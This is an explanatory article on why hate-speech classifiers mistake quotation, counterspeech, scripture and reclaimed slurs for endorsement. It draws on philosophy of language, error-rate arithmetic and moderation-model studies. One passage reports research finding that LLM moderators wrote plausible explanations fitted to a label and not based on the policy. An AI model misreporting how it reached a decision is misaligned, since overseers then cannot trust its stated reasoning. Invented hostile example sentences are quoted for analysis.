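# Quotation, scripture and reclaimed slurs: why hate-speech classifiers confuse repeating hostile words with endorsing them

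## What are hate-speech classifiers being asked to decide?

A hate-speech classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", or gives it a score for one. Social networks, news sites and AI companies rely on classifiers because nobody could read everything their users write. On Facebook and Instagram alone, people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Classifiers have trouble with posts that repeat hostile words without attacking anyone. Four posts show the range of such cases, all invented except the Bible verse.

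- Under a photograph of two grooms, a stranger writes: "Gay men are an abomination."
- A niece writes: "My uncle announced at dinner that gay men are an abomination. I was ashamed of him."
- A churchgoer posts Leviticus 18:22 from the King James Bible: "Thou shalt not lie with mankind, as with womankind: it is abomination."
- A gay man on his way to a party writes: "Gay men are an abomination, and this one is wearing sequins."

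The same five words appear in three of these posts, and the verse contains the harshest of them. A moderator who removed all four posts would silence the niece for objecting to her uncle, but leaving all four up would also leave up the insult to the grooms.

### Hate speech and slurs

Hate speech is speech that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation, though exact definitions differ. The United Nations' official definition, in *Understanding hate speech*, covers any communication that attacks people for who they are or "uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about them. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads is narrower, covering direct attacks on people but not on concepts or institutions. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compared ten definitions, five from platforms and five from international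 and civil-society bodies, and found that they share two elements, a protected target and hostile content.

The definitions differ more in their verbs than in their core. The Council of Europe's definition covers those who "advocate, incite, promote or justify hatred", and the niece does none of these. Her case is less clear under the United Nations wording, because it depends on what it means to "use" pejorative language, and in one sense she has used it. The churchgoer's verse condemns an act and names no group. Meta also allows some insulting language in political or religious discussion of homosexuality, so even the stranger's remark might be arguable under its policy.

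A sentence can be hostile without containing a slur. Under Meta's definition, a slur is a word that by its nature makes a setting hostile and frightening for people with a protected characteristic, often because it recalls past discrimination and violence. The f-word for gay men is a slur, but "abomination" is not, because people apply it to anything they detest.

### Repeating words and standing behind them

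To endorse a statement is to put it forward as one's own view. Reported speech presents words as someone else's, by direct quotation or paraphrase, as in the niece's first sentence. Philosophers of language make a related distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes that bananas have a peel is using the word "bananas", while someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters is mentioning it.

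*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to online abuse, where the thing a writer mentions is usually another person's statement. Counterspeech answers, refutes or condemns hateful speech, and it often has to repeat part of its target. In one of the paper's examples, a post claims that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats the hostile clause in full while tracing the charge to medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 such pairs, some about hate and some about misinformation, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. Online writers also tend to leave out the quotation marks that would mark borrowed words, as the niece did.

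A person can quote a statement and endorse it at the same time. If the niece had ended with "and he's right, you know", she would have been both reporting her uncle's words and endorsing them. Philosophers disagree about how far quotation protects a speaker, especially when the quoted word is a slur. The data that Gligorić and colleagues used don't include approving quotations, because every mention in them comes from counterspeech. A program could therefore score well on that data by detecting disagreement and still misclassify an approving quotation.

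A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt, often for solidarity or pride. Those members are the in-group, and everyone else is the out-group. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) count a use as reclaimed when it expresses pride, camaraderie or in-group identity within the community that reclaimed the word, and as derogatory when it disparages or targets that community. The f-word that one gay man uses fondly to another is still an insult from a hostile passer-by. The word is the same in both cases, so the difference lies in who is speaking, to whom, and in what setting. The man in sequins does something similar with a whole sentence, but his text includes a clue, the words "this one".

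### From a score to a removal

Many classifiers estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is hateful or breaks a given rule. The operator then picks a threshold above which the system acts. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, takes a rule in ordinary language together with a post and returns the probability that the post breaks the rule. In their audit, Chance and Chang set its threshold at 0.5. For Perspective API, an older scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, they set the threshold at 0.7 on its score for attacks on identity. A post scoring 0.6 would be flagged by ShieldGemma but not by Perspective API, although 0.6 need not mean the same thing in both. Two other moderation models in the audit, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, return only a verdict, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

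Perspective API's last day is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its likely successors are language models that apply a written policy to each post. Some of them, including ShieldGemma, still use a threshold.

Platforms choose separately what to do with a post that scores above the threshold. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a different system determines whether to delete it, demote it so that it reaches fewer people, or send it to human reviewers. An earlier version of Coral, a comment system for news sites, was gentler. It warned commenters whose drafts scored too high and let them rewrite, and it held a comment for a moderator only if the second draft also exceeded the threshold. If the niece's post were mistakenly scored too high, Coral's system would briefly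 annoy her, while Meta's could delete the post.

### Two kinds of mistake

A false positive is a harmless post that the system marks hateful. A false negative is a hateful post that it marks harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system processes 1,000 posts:

| Posts | Marked hateful | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless, repeating hostile words | 25 | 25 | 50 |
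| Harmless, all others | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| All posts | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly marks as hateful, and the false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that it misses. Harmless posts that it correctly leaves unmarked are true negatives, and hateful posts that it correctly marks are true positives.

False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) = 45 ÷ (45 + 855) = 5%

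False negative rate = false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true positives) = 20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 20%

Accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, is a poor guide when hateful posts are rare. This system reaches 93.5%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 90%. The overall false positive rate also hides a large difference between two groups of harmless posts. The system wrongly flags 25 of the 50 that repeat hostile words (50%), compared with 20 of the other 850 (about 2.4%). People like the niece write one in eighteen of the harmless posts but receive more than half of the false positives.

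Platforms tend to publish a different figure, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) calls this "enforcement precision" and puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. (The invented system manages 80 out of 125, or 64%.) Meta's figure covers removals under all of the company's rules, not only the one on hate. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that about one removal in ten was a mistake, and also that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all the pieces of content people produced. Both figures describe the same errors, but the second makes them look much rarer because it divides by all content. Neither gives the chance that a harmless post quoting a slur will be removed, because calculating that requires the number of such posts. Gligorić and colleagues come closer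 by measuring the share of counterspeech that a model marks as hateful. This false positive rate can be high even when the rate for a whole platform is low.

Raising the threshold usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives, as Google explains in its machine-learning course. If a higher threshold led the invented system to mark 60 hateful posts instead of 80, and 18 harmless ones instead of 45, the false positive rate would fall from 5% to 2% and the false negative rate would double to 40%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2025 that the company would require much higher confidence before its filters took content down, and conceded that it would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

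A threshold can only separate posts that have different scores. If the stranger's insult and the niece's complaint both score 0.9, any threshold the operator chooses will remove both or keep both.

### Meaning, intent and effect

A single "hateful" label combines three questions: what the words mean and whom they are about, what the speaker intends by posting them, and how the post affects its readers. The stranger's post is the easiest of the four to judge because all three answers lead to the same label.

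| Post | Meaning of the words | Speaker's intent | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's remark | Gay men are vile | To insult the grooms | Hurts the grooms and other gay readers |
| The niece's complaint | The same claim, credited to her uncle | To condemn the claim | Supports gay readers, though the sentence may still sting |
| The churchgoer's verse | Sex between men is forbidden and detestable | Unclear: worship, study or attack | Depends on the place; under the wedding photograph, much like the stranger's |
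| The party guest's joke | The same claim, turned on himself | To mock the claim | Amuses friends, may puzzle or offend strangers |

Girón and colleagues built a classifier that separates some of these questions. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, each separately. Eight concern the attack itself, including whether there is a protected target, a hostile tone, a slur or incitement to violence. One asks whether the writer endorses the words or is quoting or satirizing them, and one asks whether a reasonable member of the targeted group would feel attacked. A small decision tree then turns the ten answers into a label. The researchers chose not to set a single rule for combining the answers because different datasets use different definitions of hate speech. None of the questions asks whether the writer belongs to the group. The answer to the slur question can therefore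 be "yes" for both a reclaimed slur and an insult, and only the other answers, such as those on hostile tone, endorsement and likely harm, can then distinguish them.

Platform rules depend heavily on intent. Meta allows people to share slurs or someone else's speech to condemn or report it, and to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, if their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. But nobody can observe an intention. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) argue in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media* that short texts carry too little evidence of intent and that training labels reduce it to "hateful" or "not hateful". Of the 42 dataset papers they reviewed, 20 mentioned intent in the annotation instructions and 15 gave annotators any context, such as the surrounding conversation. In moderation, "intent"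 therefore has to mean the intent that a reasonable reader would infer from the post and its setting, so a sincere writer's post may still be removed if it contains too few clues.

Judging a post by its effect avoids having to guess what its writer intended. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* presents Perspective this way, as a tool for predicting how others in a conversation are likely to perceive a comment. But readers differ, and a post can distress people without attacking them. A woman who recounts the abuse a man shouted at her on a train may upset others who have been through the same, and a rule based only on distress would penalise her along with him. In the version of TikTok's definition that Wang and colleagues consulted in May 2024, either intent or effect is enough, since it covers content that "intends to or does attack" people for a protected attribute.

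Other rules depend only on the words used. The advertising section of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans slurs in any context, including contexts the company permits in ordinary posts. A classifier that flagged every slur would suit the advertising rule well, but on ordinary posts it would be wrong each time someone quoted a slur to condemn it.

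## When does repeating hostile words count as endorsing them?

### Between using words and mentioning them

Philosophers have a simple test for whether someone is using a word or only mentioning it. If the word is being used, a synonym can usually replace it without making a true sentence false. Replacing "attorneys" with "lawyers" doesn't affect whether "Attorneys charge by the hour" is true, but it makes "'Attorneys' has nine letters" false.

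The niece's complaint about her uncle falls somewhere in between. She wrote that he announced that gay men are an abomination. Replacing "an abomination" with "detestable" would still give a fair account of what he said. If she had quoted him directly, as in "My uncle said, 'Gay men are an abomination,'" the same change would make her report false, since he never said "detestable". In an indirect report like hers, the writer uses words to describe someone else's claim without asserting it.

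Paraphrase can also mix the speaker's words with the writer's. If someone writes "My uncle says the perverts next door have adopted a child", the grammar doesn't show whether the uncle said "perverts" or the writer substituted it for "the couple". What linguists call free indirect speech omits even the reporting verb: "Uncle Ray won't be coming to the wedding. Gay men are an abomination, and he has his standing at church to think about." Most readers will attribute the second sentence to Ray, although it has neither quotation marks nor "he said". Quotation marks can also express hostility, as when a writer puts the word "marriage" in quotation marks to imply that two grooms aren't really married.

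An ironic speaker repeats a view in order to reject it. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out this idea in "Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction" (1981), against the traditional theory that an ironist says one thing and means the opposite. On their account, someone who says "What lovely weather" in a downpour is echoing a forecast or a hope to show that it did not come true. They later made the idea part of relevance theory, their general account of communication. Jusińska (2021) explains in *Slur Reclamation* that an ironic speaker in that theory may echo a real remark, a thought that someone might have, or a general social norm. The man in sequins quotes nobody in particular, so a search for the source of his sentence would not lead to any one speaker.

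Echoes can also be approving. If the forecaster promised a lovely day and the sun comes out, someone who says "A lovely day" is repeating the forecast with satisfaction. Listeners tell the two kinds of echo apart by the weather, the tone of voice and the speaker's face, but readers of a post have only the words and whatever they know of the setting.

### Who stands behind the words

In his essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles. The animator speaks or types the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they express and who answers for it. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a president, each of them fills a different role. The stranger who made the remark about the grooms filled all three.

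| Post | Animator | Author of the hostile words | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's remark | The stranger | The stranger | The stranger |
| The niece's complaint | The niece | Her uncle, or the niece if she paraphrased | Her uncle |
| The churchgoer's verse | The churchgoer | The Bible's writers and translators | The verse's writers, and perhaps the churchgoer |
| The party guest's joke | The guest | The guest, borrowing a stock insult | The people he is mocking |

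Endorsing a statement means becoming what Goffman calls its principal, the person whose position it expresses. People can endorse words they didn't write, as when someone recites centuries-old scripture with conviction. They don't need to type the words either. Someone who taps a share button becomes the animator of another person's post, the one who transmits its words, but the tap alone doesn't show whether they are also a principal.

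A single post can have more than one principal. The uncle is the principal of the claim about gay men, while the niece is the principal of the sentence containing it and of the next one, "I was ashamed of him." A program that gives the whole post one label has to determine which principal the label describes.

### Does quotation cancel a slur's offence?

Goffman's roles clear the niece of responsibility for "abomination". The case is harder if her uncle used a slur. Suppose he applied the f-word to a neighbour called Tom, and she spells the word out in one of two ways:

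- Direct quotation: My uncle said, "Tom is a f-word."
- Indirect report: My uncle said that Tom is a f-word.

She isn't the principal of the insult in either sentence. Whether she has still done something offensive depends on where a slur's offence comes from. In a reply to two critics, the philosopher Robin Jeshion (2025) describes how they divide the competing theories into content and non-content views. On content views, a slur conveys a pejorative message, either through its meaning or through the conventions for using it. On non-content views, the offence comes from something else.

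Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore defended a non-content view in 2013. They argued that slurs are prohibited words and that people take offence because a speaker has broken the prohibition, whatever the word means. The prohibition covers the word itself, so the niece breaks it in both sentences, and so would a lexicographer who wrote out the slur to define it. Anderson and Lepore wrote that "we insist upon silentism as policy" (quoted in Bianchi, *Call me by my name*, 2024), meaning that people should stop using and mentioning slurs altogether until the words lose their power to offend.

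Content theorists expect the two sentences to behave differently from a direct insult, but they disagree about how. Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, distinguishes four kinds of content theory. On Christopher Hom's theory, the contempt is part of what a slur asserts. Calling Tom the f-word means, roughly, that being gay gives him certain bad traits, and that he ought to be treated badly in certain ways because of them. The niece derogates nobody, because she only displays this claim in the direct quotation and attributes it to her uncle in the indirect report. On Hom's theory, even a sentence without quotation can contain a slur and derogate nobody. One of his examples condemns institutions for treating Chinese people as [slur], and the writer is plainly on the side of the people the slur targets.

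Other theorists treat the contempt as a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted. "Andy quit smoking" and "Andy did not quit smoking" both presuppose that Andy used to smoke. Similarly, denying that Tom is an f-word still insults gay men, which Hom's theory has trouble explaining. Quotation normally blocks a presupposition, so the direct quotation should be harmless. For the indirect report, much depends on whose attitude the slur presupposes. In Philippe Schlenker's version it is the speaker's, but the role of speaker can shift to the person being reported, so the contempt could be the uncle's.

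The two remaining kinds of theory treat the contempt as something added to what the sentence asserts. "Poor but honest" and "poor and honest" state the same facts, but "but" adds a hint that the combination is unusual. Some theorists think that a slur adds a derogatory hint in the same way, and call this a conventional implicature. Others, including Jeshion, think that it expresses contempt directly. If the added contempt always belongs to whoever produces the word, as the linguist Christopher Potts argued in 2005, then the niece expresses contempt for gay men when she uses the indirect report. Only quotation marks, as in the other sentence, could prevent this.

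Readers' reactions don't match any of these predictions exactly. In an experiment that Bianchi published with two colleagues in 2019, people judged a speaker who reported a slur less offensive than one who applied it directly, but still somewhat offensive. Beaver and Stanley call slurs "hyper-projective" because some of their effects survive quotation, while most other meanings of this kind do not. The remaining offence supports Anderson and Lepore, but the reduction is harder for them to explain. They could answer that some breaches of a prohibition are worse than others, but they would then have to explain why reporting a slur is a lesser breach.

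Content theorists can reply that derogating people is different from offending them. The uncle derogates Tom and the niece derogates nobody, but a gay reader may still flinch at the word on the screen. This defence is reasonable, but content theorists still need another explanation for why the reader flinches.

On Renée Bolinger's theory, a slur offends because the speaker chose it when a neutral word was available, and the choice is a sign of the speaker's attitude. Someone who spells out a slur only to mention it has also made a choice, since they could have used "the f-word" instead. Bolinger links that choice to milder but still unattractive attitudes, from insensitivity to enjoyment of saying shocking things. This would explain why a quoted slur offends less than a direct one without being harmless. Ritchie kept mentions of slurs to a minimum because of a similar worry. Elisabeth Camp,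 another philosopher of language, took the opposite view in 2013, arguing that readers can understand the force of slurs only through examples they feel for themselves.

Lepore has since rejected the taboo explanation in *Inflammatory Language*, along with theories based on meaning, because not every occurrence of a slur stings. In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, Stojnić and Lepore (2025) summarise the replacement, which traces the sting to articulations, the particular ways of pronouncing or writing a word that have gathered ugly associations. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony (2025) objects that an articulation offends only because people recognise it as an articulation of a particular word. Masking a slur helps test this dispute. Readers of a post about a homophobic uncle know which word "the f-word" stands for, yet few would find it as painful as the word itself.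 This favours Stojnić and Lepore, although a defender of Antony's position could argue that "the f-word" is a separate expression that refers to the slur.

### When an outsider uses a reclaimed slur

A gay man who fondly calls a friend the f-word is applying the word to his friend, not quoting someone, so neither quotation marks nor a reporting verb can explain why it does no harm. The usual explanation is that the word has acquired a second, friendly meaning. Anderson and Lepore object that if a reclaimed slur were ambiguous in the way "bank" is, a heterosexual stranger could choose the friendly meaning, just as anyone can use "bank" for the side of a river, but strangers usually can't.

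Bianchi's account, first published in 2014, explains reclaimed slurs without giving them a second meaning. On this account, people who use a slur for their own group in a friendly way echo its hostile use while showing that they reject the hostility, as ironic speakers do. In Bianchi's example, which Jusińska discusses, Al and Bob are gay friends, and Al says he is sure that their new colleague Tom is an f-word. Al is seriously asserting that Tom is gay, but he is echoing and mocking the norm that gay men deserve contempt.

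A heterosexual colleague might share Al's attitude exactly, but on Bianchi's account he can't make it unmistakable, because anyone who overheard him could take the remark as an insult. Belonging to the group is strong but not conclusive evidence that a speaker rejects the slur's contempt. So an outsider will usually fail to make his attitude clear, but may succeed among people who know him well.

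Jeshion, in work from 2020 that Jusińska sets out in detail, holds that the word does acquire a new meaning. At first, ordinary conventions govern it. Some speakers then break those conventions, others imitate them, and eventually a new convention settles beside the old one or replaces it. Jeshion describes two common ways in which this happens:

- **Pride reclamation:** members of the group use the word openly, with pride, and present it to everyone as a fitting name for them. "Queer" and "Black" are examples.
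- **Insular reclamation:** members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and don't offer it to outsiders as a name. The n-word is the main example.

Whether outsiders may use the word therefore depends on its history. After pride reclamation, they in effect have the group's permission. After insular reclamation, they generally still may not use it, because the friendly use expresses a shared experience of discrimination that they haven't had. Researchers have since asked annotators to apply the two categories to real posts.

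The history of "queer" supports Jeshion's point about permission, though it was messier than the scheme suggests. In 1990, members of the activist group Queer Nation helped to produce a flyer, "Queers Read This", which urged readers at New York's Gay Pride parade to take up the word as a form of resistance. Academics then named a field queer studies, and television made the word a fashionable synonym for "gay". Outsiders can now use "queer" respectfully, but hostile speakers never stopped using it as an insult, so a reader still has to check which way an outsider means it.

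Ritchie accepts the second meaning and builds the restriction on outsiders into it. An indexical is an expression whose reference depends on the context in which someone says it, as "here" depends on the place. Ritchie argues that "we" depends on the speaker's social position as well. A woman who says "We are less likely to contract the disease than men are" is talking about women, and a man can't say the same thing in the same words. Ritchie's main example is a speaker who announces that she is going out with her "bitches" tonight. It has two possible meanings:

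- Hostile: I'm going out with my women, and they are contemptible for being women.
- Reclaimed: I'm going out with my women, and we women are admirable for being women.

The reclaimed meaning requires the speaker to be one of the women that "we" refers to. If a man says the sentence, it misfires or his listeners take it in the hostile sense, even if he means well. Ritchie uses "we" rather than "I" because a woman with a low opinion of herself can still say the sentence in praise of women. A woman can also use the word in its hostile sense, so being a woman makes the friendly reading possible but doesn't guarantee it.

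In *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry*, Cepollaro (2017) replies that such an elaborate meaning is unnecessary, and that the restriction comes from who has the authority to use the word in a reclaimed way. Ritchie's account has the most difficulty with outsiders whom the group accepts. Randall Kennedy, a legal scholar and author of a book on the n-word, argues that some white people may properly feel entitled to use it within a close friendship with a Black person. Bianchi can explain this easily, since close friends know each other's attitudes. Ritchie has to say either that the white friend counts as a member of the group during the conversation, or that he does utter a slur but nobody present minds.

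Bianchi's echo account has more trouble with words like "queer", which many people now use without echoing anyone. Bianchi accepts that the meaning of such words has changed. Jusińska combines the echo and ambiguity theories, proposing that echoing starts the change and a new meaning completes it. That combination fits the words' histories best, though Cepollaro (2018), in *Negative or Positive?*, finds shortcomings in the prohibition, ambiguity and echo accounts.

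### When reclamation succeeds

A use can count as reclaimed under these theories and still achieve very little. In *The successes of reclamation*, Cepollaro and López de Sa (2023) separate felicity from accomplishment. A use is felicitous if it counts as a move within a practice of reclaiming the slur, and accomplished if it achieves the goals of that practice, such as expressing pride, building solidarity or undermining discrimination. The party guest's joke about himself could be felicitous among friends who know what he is mocking without changing any homophobe's mind.

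There is some evidence that reclaiming a slur can change perceptions. According to Ritchie, Adam Galinsky and colleagues found in 2013 that people who labelled themselves with a slur felt more powerful, and that observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. Labelling oneself also made the slur seem less negative. These findings don't show that discrimination fell. Some members of targeted groups reject reclamation altogether. The writer Jabari Asim argued in 2007 that Black people who embrace the n-word remain tied to the white delusions behind it, whereas Kennedy sees defiance in many such uses.

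A group can also win acceptance for a reclaimed word but lose the purpose of reclaiming it. The linguist Robin Brontsema, whose work Jusińska discusses, argues that this happened to "Black". Activists meant it to be confrontational, but many white people adopted it as a polite substitute for "Negro" and kept their prejudices.

### What this means for a classifier

If Ritchie is right, the same sentence has a reclaimed meaning only when a woman writes it. A program that sees only the sentence can't tell whether it has that meaning, however well it processes English. Even knowing the writer's sex wouldn't always be enough, since women can use the word with contempt too.

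On Bianchi's account, the text alone is more useful in some cases, because the test is whether a reader can see that the writer rejects the contempt. A writer can show this in words, as the party guest does with "this one is wearing sequins". If a post contains no such clue, a classifier would need information about the writer, the audience and the conversation. On Jeshion's account, it would also need information about the current standing of each word. A classifier trained on posts written before the wider public accepted "queer" would still treat a respectful outsider's use of the word as suspicious.

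A platform may also care about more than endorsement. If Anderson and Lepore's 2013 view or Bolinger's current view is right, the niece who spells out her uncle's slur has done something offensive even while condemning him. Zeman (2025), in *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument*, argues that uses commonly considered non-derogatory cause harm, and considers whether that is a reason to ban them. A classifier could therefore be right to flag the niece's post under a rule that judges posts by their effect on readers, though the same post with the slur masked would probably deserve a lower score.

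## Why does a speaker's stance get lost inside a classifier?

A speaker's stance is whether they endorse, condemn or just report the words they post. Meta's rules let the niece repeat her uncle's remark because she plainly condemns it, so a system enforcing those rules has to take her stance into account. Word lists, models trained on labelled posts and large language models applying a written policy can all lose this information, at different points.

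### Word lists

The simplest automated filter is a word list. The program blocks a post if any word in it matches a list of banned words. Some programs first undo simple disguises, such as a zero in place of the letter "o". Nothing else in the post affects the result, so if the niece had quoted a slur, adding "I was ashamed of him" would have made no difference. The stranger's insult to the grooms would get through, since a list of slurs wouldn't include "abomination".

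The operator can write exceptions, such as allowing a post in which "he called me" comes before the slur. But people report speech in far more ways than a list of phrases could cover, and an abuser could type the same three words to get past the filter.

A filter can use machine learning and still behave much like a word list. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the machine-learning chat filter on the live-streaming platform Twitch. AutoMod flagged 6.8% of the hateful messages in two datasets of implicit hate, meaning hostility that doesn't depend on slurs or other explicit abuse. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages it had missed, it removed every one. Those messages were already hostile, so AutoMod must have been responding to the slurs.

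### Models fine-tuned on labelled posts

A fine-tuned classifier begins as a language model that has already learned general patterns from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on posts that human annotators have labelled "hateful" or "not hateful". It scores a new post in four steps:

1. It splits the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers.
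2. It repeatedly adjusts each token's numbers to reflect the tokens around it. "Abomination" therefore ends up with different numbers after "my uncle announced" than after "you are an".
3. It condenses the whole post into a single number, z, which is higher the more the post resembles those that annotators called hateful.
4. It converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), and the operator compares the score with a threshold.

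Stance can enter at the second step, because the surrounding words affect how the model represents "abomination". Whether they also affect the score depends on training. For each labelled post, the training program adjusts the model slightly to bring its score closer to the label, without any information about why the annotators chose that label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* points out that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the examples. The classifier can therefore learn Meta's exception for people who condemn slurs only from posts that the exception protects. If the training data contain few of them, or if annotators labelled them hateful, the classifier won't learn the exception. If Meta changes the exception, developers have to retrain the classifier on new labels.

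The training data usually leave out the conversation as well. Castelle observed in *The Linguistic Ideologies of Deep Abusive Language Classification* (2018) that researchers trained and compared their systems on stand-alone utterances, each with a label. One of Castelle's datasets came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where users had flagged rude comments as they read them in context. A comment such as "Well done, genius" might be rude under one question and friendly under another. The classifier would then receive the same text with two different labels, and could at best give it a score somewhere in between.

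### Language models given a written policy

A large language model can apply a policy without learning it from labelled posts. In the system at Meta that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, the model receives an instruction, the policy text and the content to review. It writes out its reasoning, states whether the content breaks the policy, and gives the probability that it does. Some moderation models skip the reasoning. ShieldGemma, for example, is asked whether a post breaks the rule, and its score is based on how likely it is to answer "Yes" rather than "No", as Chance and Chang explain.

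This design gives the model more ways to take stance into account. The policy can state the exception for condemnation, and the model's reasoning can cover who said what. The example input that Liu and colleagues print also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. A written policy doesn't guarantee better results, though. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its policy-reading model.

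Stance can get lost because the policy doesn't mention it. ShieldGemma's standard hate-speech policy lists racial slurs as a violation but doesn't mention reclaimed ones. Stance can also get lost when the policy has an exception and the model doesn't apply it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, which runs to about 3,000 words. They asked two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to cite the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Each model also left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited, though many of those rules may not have applied to the posts.

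The reasoning may not reliably show how the model reached its decision, either. Liu and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When they rewarded only a correct final label, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost empty. Models that had first learned from example answers kept writing well-organised explanations, but often fitted plausible reasons to the label without basing them on the policy. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well helped. In the older models that Chance and Chang tested, adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the explanations more than the decisions. Words from the definition of reclaimed use even appeared in explanations of why a post was derogatory. An explanation that mentions community identity is therefore weak evidence that the model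 has identified the writer's stance.

Reasoning can also make the score less useful. By the time the model gives its probability, the reasoning has usually stated a conclusion, so most scores fall close to 0 or 1, and moving the threshold between those extremes affects few posts. Liu and colleagues spread the scores out by generating several lines of reasoning for each post and combining the results.

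### Why training favours flagging every slur

Suppose that 1,000 posts contain a slur. In 900 of them the writer is attacking someone, and the other 100 are harmless quotations, complaints and reclaimed uses. A rule that flags all 1,000 is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 90%. But its false positive rate is 100%, because it flags all 100 harmless posts.

Nobody has to program a classifier to follow this rule, because training can lead it there. Training usually minimises the average of a penalty called log loss. A hateful post with score p incurs a penalty of −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm, and a harmless post with the same score incurs −ln(1 − p). Both penalties grow as the score moves away from the label. If the classifier has learned only to detect the slur, it has to give all 1,000 posts the same score, and the average penalty is:

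L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when 0.9 ÷ p = 0.1 ÷ (1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. Every post therefore scores 0.9, including one in which a woman reports what a man shouted at her, and a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 flags them all.

A classifier that also detected stance could do better, but only if it rarely mistook attacks for harmless posts. Say it recognises a share h of the harmless posts and wrongly clears a share m of the hostile ones. Compared with flagging everything, it gets 100h more posts right and 900m more wrong. Its accuracy is higher only if 100h > 900m, or h > 9m. A classifier that recognises 60% of the harmless posts has to miss fewer than 6.7% of the hostile ones to come out ahead. If it misses 70 of the 900, it loses to the cruder rule on accuracy:

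| Classifier | Hostile posts flagged (of 900) | Harmless posts left up (of 100) | Accuracy | False positive rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every slur | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Detects stance imperfectly | 830 | 60 | 89% | 40% | 0.73 |

Macro-F1, in the last column, reverses the ranking. The F1 score for a category is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of posts correctly placed in the category, FP the number wrongly placed there and FN the number wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "hateful" and "harmless", so the 100 harmless posts together count as much as the 900 hostile ones.

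Even macro-F1 does little to reveal this error in a larger test set, where harmless posts with slurs are a tiny part of the harmless category. Suppose the 1,000 posts belong to a set of 50,000, and the classifier is right about 95% of the other 49,000. If it flags every post with a slur, its overall accuracy is 94.9%. If it classifies all 1,000 slur posts correctly, its accuracy is 95.1%. Developers who looked only at the overall score could easily miss the difference.

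Real datasets can be similarly lopsided. In one collection of 24,783 tweets, gathered by searching for terms from a hate-speech lexicon, 83% are labelled "hate speech" or "offensive", according to the counts in van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*. Majumdar and colleagues found the opposite imbalance in a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, where 2.7% broke the rules. That imbalance favours a system that removes nothing.

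Accuracy can hide missed hostility in the same way. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked models to flag only texts whose authors showed harmful intent. On 20,000 online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 92% accurate but found only 25% of the comments with such intent, while GPT-5.2 was 91% accurate and found 33%.

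Developers can counteract this by giving rare harmless posts more weight in training, but they first have to find them. The label "not hateful" doesn't separate posts that quote a slur to condemn it from posts that contain no hostile words at all.

### Clues outside the post

Some of the best clues to a post's stance are outside it, such as the post it answers. Someone who replies "He's right" to the stranger's remark about the grooms endorses it without using a hostile word, while someone who replies "People still say this?" is objecting to it. A classifier that receives only the replies has little evidence of either stance.

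A running joke or an earlier argument may also matter, and one preceding comment often doesn't show it. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) tested whether context helps, but its systems that used context received only the parent comment, the one the post replied to. Human annotators who examined context also had the discussion's title.

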